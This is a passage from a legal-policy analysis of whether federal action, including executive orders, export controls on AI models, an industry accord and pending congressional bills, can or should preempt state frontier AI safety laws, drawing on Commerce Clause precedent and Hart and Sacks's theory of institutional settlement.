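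Courts can also protect people outside a state. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, they can strike down state laws that interfere too much with interstate commerce, even when Congress has not legislated on the subject.

Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. If New York charged a registration fee only to developers based in other states, it would very probably lose in court. Laws that treat everyone alike face a more lenient test, set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona, which would have forced it to build a $200,000 packing plant when it already had one in California. The Court struck down the order and said that a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

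Some litigants thought a further rule barred state laws whose practical effect is to control business in other states. The pork producers relied on it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and all nine justices rejected it. The rule would have endangered many ordinary state laws, because they affect how companies behave elsewhere.

The *Pike* test survived, but its results are now harder to predict. The producers lost by five votes to four. Some of the five justices in the majority thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh the welfare of pigs against the costs to farmers, and that voters and their representatives should make such choices. This is a claim about which decisions belong to courts, so it leaves Congress free to override California's pork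 law.

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published a few weeks before California enacted SB 53, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that AI bills in California and New York risked imposing costs on other states that far outweighed the bills' local benefits. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Under *Ross*, their argument would probably fail against the laws the states later enacted. Those laws mostly require paperwork and treat local and outside developers alike, and New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

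Courts would be more likely to strike down a state law that forced developers to retrain their models. *Ross* left in place a line of older cases about trains and trucks. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), the Court struck down a limit on the length of trains because railroads had to break up long trains before they reached Arizona or run shorter ones through the neighboring states too. On Frazier's account of training runs, a law that required retraining would be more like Arizona's limit than the pork law in *Ross*.

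### How electricity and airport noise were divided

In *AI Federalism*, LawAI's Bullock argues that nobody can sensibly divide authority over a new technology at the start, because the right division depends on which problems the technology causes, and people learn that only by using it. Electricity is one of the paper's two main examples.

American homes began to use electricity in the 1880s. It traveled as direct current, so the power plant had to be within a few miles of the customer, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current later let companies send power much farther, and from 1907 states took over as the main regulators. Then power began to cross state lines. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not raise the price that a local company charged for electricity it sold to a company in Massachusetts, because that would burden interstate commerce. Massachusetts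 couldn't set the price either, which left no regulator able to do so until Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935. The act gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states.

An official in 1890 could not have drawn that line, because there was no interstate wholesale market to regulate. The line also divides activities, so neither level of government regulates all of electricity; states still license electricians, for example.

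Airport noise took even longer. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, but noise became a serious national dispute only after jets arrived. In 1962 the Supreme Court made the county that ran Pittsburgh's airport compensate a homeowner who lived under a flight path. This gave local governments a reason to control noise, and some tried. In 1973 the Court struck down a night curfew on jets in Burbank, California, by five votes to four, because federal law already controlled the field. Airport owners, often cities, kept some power to restrict noise until Congress narrowed it in 1990. Authority over noise was hard to assign because planes are part of interstate commerce, but their noise mainly affects people who live near airports.

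Fu and Phillips-Robins studied a wider set of technologies and also found that Congress rarely settles the whole division of authority between the federal government and the states at once. They report that Congress tends to act after state rules have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched, and that it usually replaces the state rules it displaces with a federal rule.

This history is stronger evidence against a sweeping and permanent federal bar than for leaving frontier developers to the states. Bullock concedes that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce and that the federal government would ideally be its main regulator. Fu and Phillips-Robins call model development the strongest case for federal regulation. A gradual division of authority can also begin with the federal government, as it did with nuclear power, which started as a federal monopoly.

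### Whether a slow pattern fits a fast technology

Congress had about fifty years to work out who should regulate electricity, but frontier models change greatly within a year, and a legislature that waits until the facts are settled may never act. Bullock acknowledges two reasons to preempt earlier than Congress did in the past: a polarized Congress finds it hard to pass a series of narrow laws, and bad early rules can become hard to remove.

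Rapid change also makes an early division more likely to be wrong. SB 53 allows for change by requiring a state department to review the law's main definitions every year, including the computing threshold. State legislatures can also move quickly. Pritzker signed a little over nine months after Newsom did.

The kind of harm matters more than the speed. Early electrical systems caused many small accidents, and regulators could learn from each one. Airport noise was miserable for the people under the flight path, but a bad rule could be replaced before it did irreparable damage. With AI, regulators might discover that authority was in the wrong place only after an AI-assisted attack had killed thousands of people. When a mistake could do that much harm, Congress has good reason to set a minimum early, before it knows how best to divide authority. It has much less reason to forbid stricter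 state rules at the same time, since its first minimum might be too low.

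## Whether Washington has made a decision that binds the states

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so any federal decision that displaces the state laws must have come from the executive branch. Since December 2025, President Trump and the federal agencies have joined a lawsuit against one state's AI law, forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, and obtained promises from six companies about safety audits.

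The principle of institutional settlement allows for executive decisions. The Office of Price Administration, where Hart worked during World War II, set price ceilings that bound the states. In *Case v. Bowles* (1946), Washington State wanted to sell timber from its school lands to the highest bidder, as state law required. The Supreme Court held that the state could not sell above the federal ceiling. Congress had authorized the agency by statute to set maximum prices, and the agency had set the ceiling under that statute. A recent executive act on AI can bind the states in this way only if the official behind it had authority from Congress or the Constitution and used it properly.

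### The order of December 2025

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. In Executive Order 14365, Trump complained of a patchwork of state AI laws and told several agencies to act against them, but did not declare any state law void. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in a note cited here as DWT (2025), predicted that states would challenge any concrete step the administration took.

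Federal agencies have taken fewer concrete steps than Trump ordered. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found in a June 2026 commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation that only the Justice Department had met its deadline of 11 March. Broadband Breakfast reported in November on what followed.

| Instruction in the order | Agency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | Formed on 9 January 2026 |
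| Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | Not published by 22 June 2026 |
| Make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | Commerce Department | Notice not published by 22 June 2026 |
| Consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state laws | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Still waiting for Commerce's evaluation on 22 June 2026 |
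| Explain when federal law on deception displaces state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Proposed statement put out for comment on 1 July 2026 |
| Prepare a proposal for legislation | White House advisers | Framework published on 20 March 2026 |

The request for legislation suggests that the order itself settled nothing, since a president who could displace state laws alone would not need to ask Congress to do it. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), Trump's final order also put limits on the proposed legislation that an earlier draft had lacked, after opposition from members of Congress, including Republicans.

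The broadband money comes from a program of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose their share of what remains after the networks have been paid for. Even if valid, this condition wouldn't preempt state laws, because a state could keep its law and give up the money. The condition would also need a basis in statute. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let the federal government withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but Congress had written that condition into law. In 2018 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that declined to help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized it. The administration could reply that the 2021 statute gives the Commerce Department some say over how states use the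 remaining money. It is doubtful that this covers a state's AI laws, which have little to do with broadband.

### What the FCC and the FTC can preempt

The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" against state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it". The FCC had tried to control how states calculated the cost of telephone equipment when they set local rates.

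Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio. AI developers deliver their products over the internet, but so do banks and newspapers, which the FCC doesn't regulate. The agency has already lost a similar case. In 2018 it repealed the federal net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and it barred states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal the following year but struck down the blanket ban on state rules, because the FCC could not use authority it had disclaimed to stop the states. An FCC standard for AI reporting would face the same objection unless the commission could find a statute that covers AI models.

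The FTC has a better starting point, since Congress has given it power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Its two sitting commissioners voted in July to seek comment on a policy statement about preemption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law", Broadband Breakfast reports. That is too broad as a general rule, because a valid FTC regulation can displace a conflicting state law. But a policy statement, unlike a regulation, only tells the public how the commission reads a statute, and a judge can disagree.

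By inviting comments, the FTC avoided one mistake the Food and Drug Administration made before *Wyeth v. Levine*, when it gave the states no chance to respond. But inviting comments doesn't give the FTC authority it lacks. The FTC's theory also has little to do with the frontier laws. A state might be requiring deception if it forced a developer to make its model give misleading answers, but the three frontier laws forbid or penalize false statements about safety plans and risks.

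### The lawsuit over Colorado's AI law

The Justice Department's task force had its first success in a case over Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to block enforcement. About two weeks later, the department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later. WLF counts this as a win for the task force.

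If so, it was a practical win that set no legal precedent. The court acted after the state had agreed to a pause, and Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on the challengers' claims. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. It relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complains that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

Under the order, the task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Each of these grounds depends on law that existed before Trump signed the order, so the order supplies lawyers to bring these challenges without giving them a new legal argument. WLF also points out that a lawsuit can attack only one law at a time, that the challengers must prove their case, and that the department relied on xAI to sue and would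 find it harder to proceed alone.

An interstate commerce challenge to the frontier laws would be weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, because the laws mostly require paperwork. A preemption challenge would need a conflicting federal regulation, issued by an agency with authority from Congress. Free speech may be the more serious threat to the laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and other controversial content. A developer could make a similar argument against a duty to publish its assessment of catastrophic risks. California would answer that it is requiring facts about a dangerous product, and that courts are more lenient toward such requirements than toward requirements to give opinions on a political controversy.

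If a developer won such a case, California would have to accept the judgment. The judgment would show that California had used a method the Constitution forbids to both the states and Congress, but not that federal institutions had set a national policy on frontier AI.

Under the principle of institutional settlement, Colorado officials had to respect the court's order while it lasted. The legislature then changed the law through its ordinary procedure. The lawsuit may have prompted the change, though legislators had been unhappy with the original act for some time. The legislature's decision binds people in Colorado, while legislators in California, New York and Illinois are free to learn from it but have no duty to follow it.

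### Federal control over model releases

The executive branch has gone furthest in controlling which models companies release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints.

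On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for classified testing and early government access. Participation was to be voluntary, and the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had opened to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, and they returned on 1 July.

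OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company first released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it, and that Trump built it "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". The think tank is liberal and often criticizes Trump, but Conner says that experts across the political spectrum describe the system the same way.

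Conner's argument is persuasive as an account of how companies now behave. It is less helpful on whether the individual acts had legal force, because those acts rested on different kinds of authority.

The export controls have the best claim to be a duly made decision. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the executive branch wide power over the export of sensitive technology, and the Commerce Department has long treated the release of such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual public notice and comment and from most court review. The speed and secrecy of the June directive are therefore not enough to show that the procedure was improper.

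The directive's weak point is whether the statute covers what Anthropic was doing. A foreigner who uses Fable sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back, but never receives the model itself. The Commerce Department took the view in older guidance for cloud companies that letting a foreign customer run software on the provider's machines did not export the software. The department could reply that an answer explaining how to break into a bank is sensitive technology too. Anthropic was right to treat the directive as binding until a court or the department said otherwise. Hart and Sacks would have told a company with doubts to comply and appeal.

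The request to OpenAI was different, because OpenAI was legally free to refuse. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and Conner reasonably treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. A company that complies to avoid trouble is being prudent, but its compliance doesn't turn the request into a decision that others must respect.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article on the legal site Lawfare, lists what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

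Secret rules are a special difficulty for the acceptance claim because people can't accept a decision whose contents they don't know. In the 1930s, oil producers were fighting a federal limit on production when government lawyers discovered that an executive order had accidentally deleted the limit. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), prosecutors, producers and judges had all been unaware of the deletion. Congress created the *Federal Register* that year so that the public could find the executive branch's rules in one place. Some secrecy about AI testing is easy to defend, because a published test of hacking skill would lose its value and might help attackers. But that doesn't justify hiding which companies the framework covers or how a company can contest a decision.

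Lawyers writing for Just Security in June had already disagreed about Order 14409. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought Trump had created the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Congress could answer both complaints with one statute that made testing compulsory and set out how officials must decide. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would partly do this by requiring approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe that requirement as formalizing what the administration already does.

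Even where these controls are valid, they barely affect the state laws. In June 2026, Commerce decided who could use Fable. California's SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the company could do both while the model was offline. The law also lets developers redact details whose publication would endanger national security or break federal law. A conflict would take a different kind of state law, such as one requiring Anthropic to give a public university, including its foreign researchers, full access to Fable that June. That law would have had to yield while the directive lasted.

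### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House presented its accord with AI companies the same day. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

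Five days later Trump announced on social media a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate the government's work on the technology. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) notes that he did not specify its powers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted a charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity, biology and the control of models.

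In early December the SI Force and the six companies in the accord agreed on dates, which Stan lists. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

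The SI Force set these deadlines by agreement with the companies. Congress did not create the group, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the agreement "nonbinding". If Meta has no auditor on 1 January, officials can criticize the company publicly or put pressure on it in other ways, but they can't sue it for missing the deadline.

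Hart and Sacks counted private agreements among the procedures by which people settle things, but a contract settles a matter only between the people who make it. Two neighbors who agree to leave their wiring uninspected are still subject to the city's building code. Illinois didn't sign the White House accord, and its audit requirement will apply from January 2028 whatever the companies have promised Clayton. The accord and the Illinois requirement could work well together. A company that hires an auditor in 2026 will have had a year's practice before the Illinois duty begins, and the same auditor could perhaps do both jobs if it meets the state's independence rules.

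### The defense of acting without Congress

Supporters of executive action can point first to urgency. A model that finds security flaws faster than people can repair them might do great damage in the months it takes to pass a bill. Even under the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills in Congress, most measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, accepts part of this argument, allowing that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate", and proposes that Congress give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

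Urgency is a good reason to let officials stop a dangerous release, but it does little to support displacing the state frontier laws, because none of them prevents the federal government from acting in an emergency. For example, requiring a developer to send California an incident report within 15 days doesn't delay a federal response.

The president has a stronger argument in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court let executive policy displace a state statute even though Congress had not passed a law doing so. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. Meanwhile, President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims. The Court held by five votes to four that California's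 law interfered with the president's approach, although the agreement did not mention preempting state law.

If the United States and China agreed on how to monitor frontier models, and a state law interfered, *Garamendi* would help the president. It doesn't help much now, because the September accord is with American companies, and the Court in *Garamendi* relied on a long history of presidents settling their citizens' claims against foreign governments and companies. The Court also read that history narrowly in 2008, when it held in *Medellín* that President Bush could not make Texas obey an international judgment. The White House is right that AI development has foreign policy implications, but so do many other things, including steel, wheat and university admissions.

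The administration can also argue that it is using powers Congress has already granted. That is a serious argument for export controls, but for broader rules it conflicts with the Supreme Court's recent suspicion of agencies that claim large new powers under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could make a decision of great economic and political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An agency that has trouble finding authority to regulate a model will have at least as much trouble finding authority to stop a state from regulating it.

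People on both sides of the preemption debate agree that the president's power to override state laws is limited. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC and opposes preemption, wrote in December 2025 that the president lacks authority to "eliminate" state laws. Jung, who worries about a patchwork of state rules, calls Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption" in the WLF commentary.

The leading precedent on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do it. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it, which several justices thought important. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in the opinion later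 courts have relied on most, that a president's power is weakest when used against the will of Congress. A president's power over state AI laws therefore depends partly on what Congress has decided about them.

### The 99–1 vote

Hung calls the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against the moratorium a "clear rejection" of the federal effort and says it "preserved the states' role". On this reading, the Senate considered whether states should be free to regulate AI and decided that they should.

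Much supports this reading. Senators of both parties took part, and the margin was very wide. The House then accepted the Senate's version, and the budget bill became law without the moratorium three days after the Senate vote.

The other reading is that senators rejected one text and decided nothing else. The conduct of three senators supports this reading, because they evidently didn't think they had voted to leave the states alone permanently. Senator Ted Cruz had promoted the moratorium and then voted to strike it once it was clearly going to lose. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who offered the amendment to strike it, published a draft bill the following March that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, who had joined Blackburn's amendment, also supports a uniform federal standard, according to WLF.

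Hart and Sacks warned their students about this kind of inference in *The Legal Process*, which lists many reasons a legislature might fail to pass a bill. Members may have no interest in it, may think other business more pressing, may not want its sponsors to get the credit, or may like the idea but dislike the draft. An outsider who knows only that the bill failed can't tell which reason applied. Judging by their votes, Blackburn and Cantwell seem to have liked some version of the idea but disliked the draft.

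The second reading is therefore the better account of what the Senate did. It hardly weakens the states' position, because their laws don't depend on the Senate's approval. California's legislature passed SB 53 under its own authority, and on Hart's view of federal law that statute stands until somebody duly changes it.

The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Federal oil price controls had ended in 1981, and Puerto Rico later regulated gasoline wholesalers' profits. Oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market and that Puerto Rico had to respect that choice. The Court answered that there is "no federal pre-emption *in vacuo*", so anyone claiming preemption must point to a federal statute or a provision of the Constitution. Congress had stopped regulating, but the companies could not point to a law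 that barred others from doing so.

The vote matters more for the president's power than for the states'. By the time the moratorium reached the Senate floor, states that enforced their AI laws would have risked losing federal broadband money. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) notes that the funding conditions in Trump's December order resemble those Congress declined to enact that summer. A state that lost its broadband money could therefore use the vote much as the steel companies used the debates of 1947. It would have to prove only that Congress had considered nearly the same condition and left it out of the statute, not that the Senate favored state AI laws.

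## Which preemption statutes the principle would support

On Hart and Sacks's view, a valid act of Congress binds all states equally, including those that opposed it. If Congress had enacted the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, California would have had to stop enforcing its covered AI laws, even if state officials thought the moratorium was foolish. Vermont was in that position in 2016, when a weaker federal law displaced its labeling requirements for genetically modified food.

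The acceptance claim applies to good and bad statutes alike, so it can't help a senator decide whether there is good reason to vote for a preemption bill. For that, the senator needs Hart and Sacks's views on how a society should use its power to settle questions.

### Three tests for a preemption bill

Hart and Sacks did not write tests for preemption statutes, but their account of settlement suggests three:

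1. **Decision:** Does Congress decide the matter that it takes away from the states?
2. **Means:** Does the body that Congress chooses have the means to decide it well?
3. **Revision:** Can anyone change the decision in time?

The decision test follows from the reason for having official procedures. A law that blocks one procedure without using another produces an outcome that nobody has to defend. Suppose that in 1854 a statute had barred Massachusetts courts from ruling on goods burned in railroad depots, without supplying a rule of its own. The railroad would have won every dispute because nobody could have ordered it to pay, but no institution would have decided that shippers should bear the loss.

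The means test comes from the allocation claim. Hart and Sacks wanted people to have a better reason to accept a decision than that someone had to make it, so it matters whether the chosen institution can do the job. The revision test comes from the words "until duly changed". A duty to accept a mistaken rule is easier to defend if someone can correct the rule before it does much harm, which for frontier models may mean within a year or two.

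A statute that fails all three tests still binds the states. Failing a test is a reason for legislators to vote against a bill or amend it, but states cannot challenge the statute in court on that ground.

| Proposal | What Congress would decide | Who would carry it out | When states could go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nothing about how AI developers must behave | Nobody | After ten years (five in a later compromise) |
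| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | The federal AI center and licensed private auditors | After three years |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | The same subjects, plus emergency orders against dangerous models | A new Commerce Department office and licensed private auditors | Only after Congress amended the act |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and a power to block models | Still in dispute | Not public |
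| FRONTIER Act as revised | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding safety standards | A Commerce regulator and private verifiers | At once |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A Commerce regulator and private verifiers | At once |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Binding safety standards, testing and liability | Government evaluators inside the companies | At once |

The moratorium fails every test. The last three bills pass the decision test easily, partly because they take so little authority from the states. The 2026 ceilings on state regulation, which paired preemption with real federal duties, are the hard cases.

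None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action on the July bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Deciding that nobody should regulate

A decision to leave something unregulated can be a settlement. For Hart and Sacks, a society's substantive arrangements include rules about what people may do. Congress adopted such a rule in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which let airlines charge whatever passengers would pay. Since 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, had controlled interstate fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress phased out those powers by 1983 and closed the board at the end of 1984. Congress also barred states from regulating airlines' prices,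 routes and services, so that they couldn't bring back the controls it had abolished.

By then Congress knew a good deal about the subject. The board had no authority over airlines that flew only within California or Texas, and in the early 1970s those airlines charged roughly half as much as the ones it regulated for trips of similar length. Senate hearings in 1975 emphasized the comparison. Congress also left federal safety regulation in place and kept a federal official responsible for policing unfair and deceptive practices by airlines.

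The states also kept most of their aviation law. Bullock points out that the act did not affect their rules on damaged luggage, airport zoning or maneuvering an airplane on a public highway. Bullock argues that a ban on all state laws "regulating airplanes" would have been unthinkable in 1978, but the AI moratorium was about that broad.

The moratorium's definition of an "artificial intelligence system," as quoted in R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, included any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran even partly on AI. ARI (2025) examined enacted state laws and concluded that the House and Senate versions both risked covering rules on social media algorithms and data privacy. Nothing in the moratorium showed what Congress thought about those subjects.

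According to Bullock, most of the moratorium's supporters said that Congress would stop the states now and write federal rules later. They did not defend it as a decision to leave AI unregulated. The airline statute settled who should set fares, whereas the moratorium would have postponed the decision about AI while preventing the states from making one. It would also have weakened the political pressure on Congress to return to the subject.

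Supporters can reply that the moratorium eventually exempted generally applicable laws, so fraud, negligence and contract law would still have governed AI, and Congress could have judged those laws sufficient for a few years. That judgment would have been a genuine settlement, and a defensible one for some subjects. But if Congress had made it, it could have named the kinds of AI law it considered unnecessary, as it named prices, routes and services in 1978.

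The procedure made this difficult because the moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority but which may contain only provisions with a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Safety rules for AI developers would hardly have qualified. The Senate version met the budget rules by tying the moratorium to broadband funding, so a state willing to give up the money could have kept its laws. Center for American Progress (2025) attributes the moratorium's defeat to these procedural workarounds more than to opposition in principle, and notes that Senator Cruz pledged to bring the proposal back elsewhere.

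Even a narrow airline clause reached further than passengers might have expected. Northwest Airlines expelled Binyomin Ginsberg, a Minnesota rabbi, from its frequent-flyer program after 24 complaints in less than a year. Ginsberg sued, arguing that the airline had broken its duty to act in good faith, but in *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the 1978 act barred this claim. A clause about AI "development" will produce more surprises than the airline clause, whose three words were well understood and could still surprise people after 36 years.

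### Where the ceilings went further than the federal rules

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act came much closer to deciding the questions it would have taken from the states. According to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives were at immediate risk) and hire auditors licensed by the federal AI center. State attorneys general could have requested the reports and sued over violations. In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

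Roll Call reports that Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized" because the draft would enact similar duties at the federal level. The office listed as preempted another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft's text did not distinguish between the two groups, but only the frontier laws pass the decision test, because Congress would have decided what developers must disclose about catastrophic risk. The summary mentions no equivalent federal duty on training data, only a pilot program for a documentation template.

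Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". This is close to the decision test, although Steinhauser would also compare the strength of the federal and state rules. A federal rule weaker than California's can pass the decision test, provided Congress has actually chosen that rule.

The draft's main weakness was the line it drew between developing a model and deploying it. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that many state laws don't separate the two. Suppose a state barred companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The law would seem to regulate a product offered to the public, and the draft left regulation of such products to the states. But if a company could comply only by retraining the model, it would argue that the state was regulating development.

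The draft appeared to do fairly well on the means test. It would have authorized $100 million a year for the federal AI center from 2027 to 2029, ten times the center's 2026 appropriation. But an authorization only permits Congress to provide money later, and the ban on state laws would have applied whether or not Congress did so.

The sponsors rewrote the preemption clause for the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new clause drops the reference to development and would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The bill sets federal rules in each area, and in one respect the federal rule is stronger than California's, because it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody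 gets hurt.

The July text's ban on state incident reporting is still worded more broadly than the federal reporting duty. The federal definition of a critical safety incident covers frontier models, but the ban refers to incidents involving "an AI model" and doesn't mention a computing threshold. Read literally, it seems to forbid a state from requiring the maker of a small hospital triage model to report safeguard failures, even though the federal duty would not apply to that maker. A court might avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", or on the bill's protection for state rules about deployment. Congress could avoid it more reliably by adding the word "frontier" to the clause.

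The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could refer to duties that a state creates after the act passes, in which case California's law would survive, or to any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently meant to displace the existing frontier laws, since they name those laws in their summary, but judges who start from the text might well disagree.

The preemption clause could also leave a gap between state and federal enforcement. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, but the clause has no delayed starting date, so the states would apparently have to stop enforcing their laws at once. Until the federal deadline, neither government could require a framework from the country's largest AI developers. Congress could easily prevent this by making each part of the clause take effect on the same day as the matching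 federal duty.

More fundamentally, the July clause covers the wrong state laws if the aim is to protect people in other states. It would displace state disclosure and reporting duties, which leave the model unchanged, but it doesn't expressly bar a state from dictating what developers may train on, which affects users everywhere. A developer would have to challenge such a rule on other grounds, such as a conflict with the federal scheme or the burden on interstate commerce. The sponsors seem to have preempted the subjects that Congress was regulating. That satisfies the decision test but does little about the spillovers that made uniformity attractive.

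The bill provides much more opportunity to revise federal decisions than to revise its preemption of state authority, which would have no end date. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order stopping work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Developers could ask for a hearing and then go to court.

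The same part of the bill would restrain the executive branch by making these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In a commentary on the June draft, LawAI called for legislation to replace the government's use of powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". Such a statute would give federal control over releases the clear basis it has lacked, and Congress could enact this part of the bill without displacing any state law.

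The Senate draft of September 2026 is harder to judge because it had no published text. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, describes talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. This would be a substantial federal decision. But the negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests, so we cannot yet assess whether that body would have the means to do so. They had also agreed to override state laws before settling how much power the federal government would have.

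### Stronger state laws on top of a federal rule

The December bills avoid most of these drafting problems by leaving stronger state laws in force. This matters most for the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The federal AI center could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, which would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

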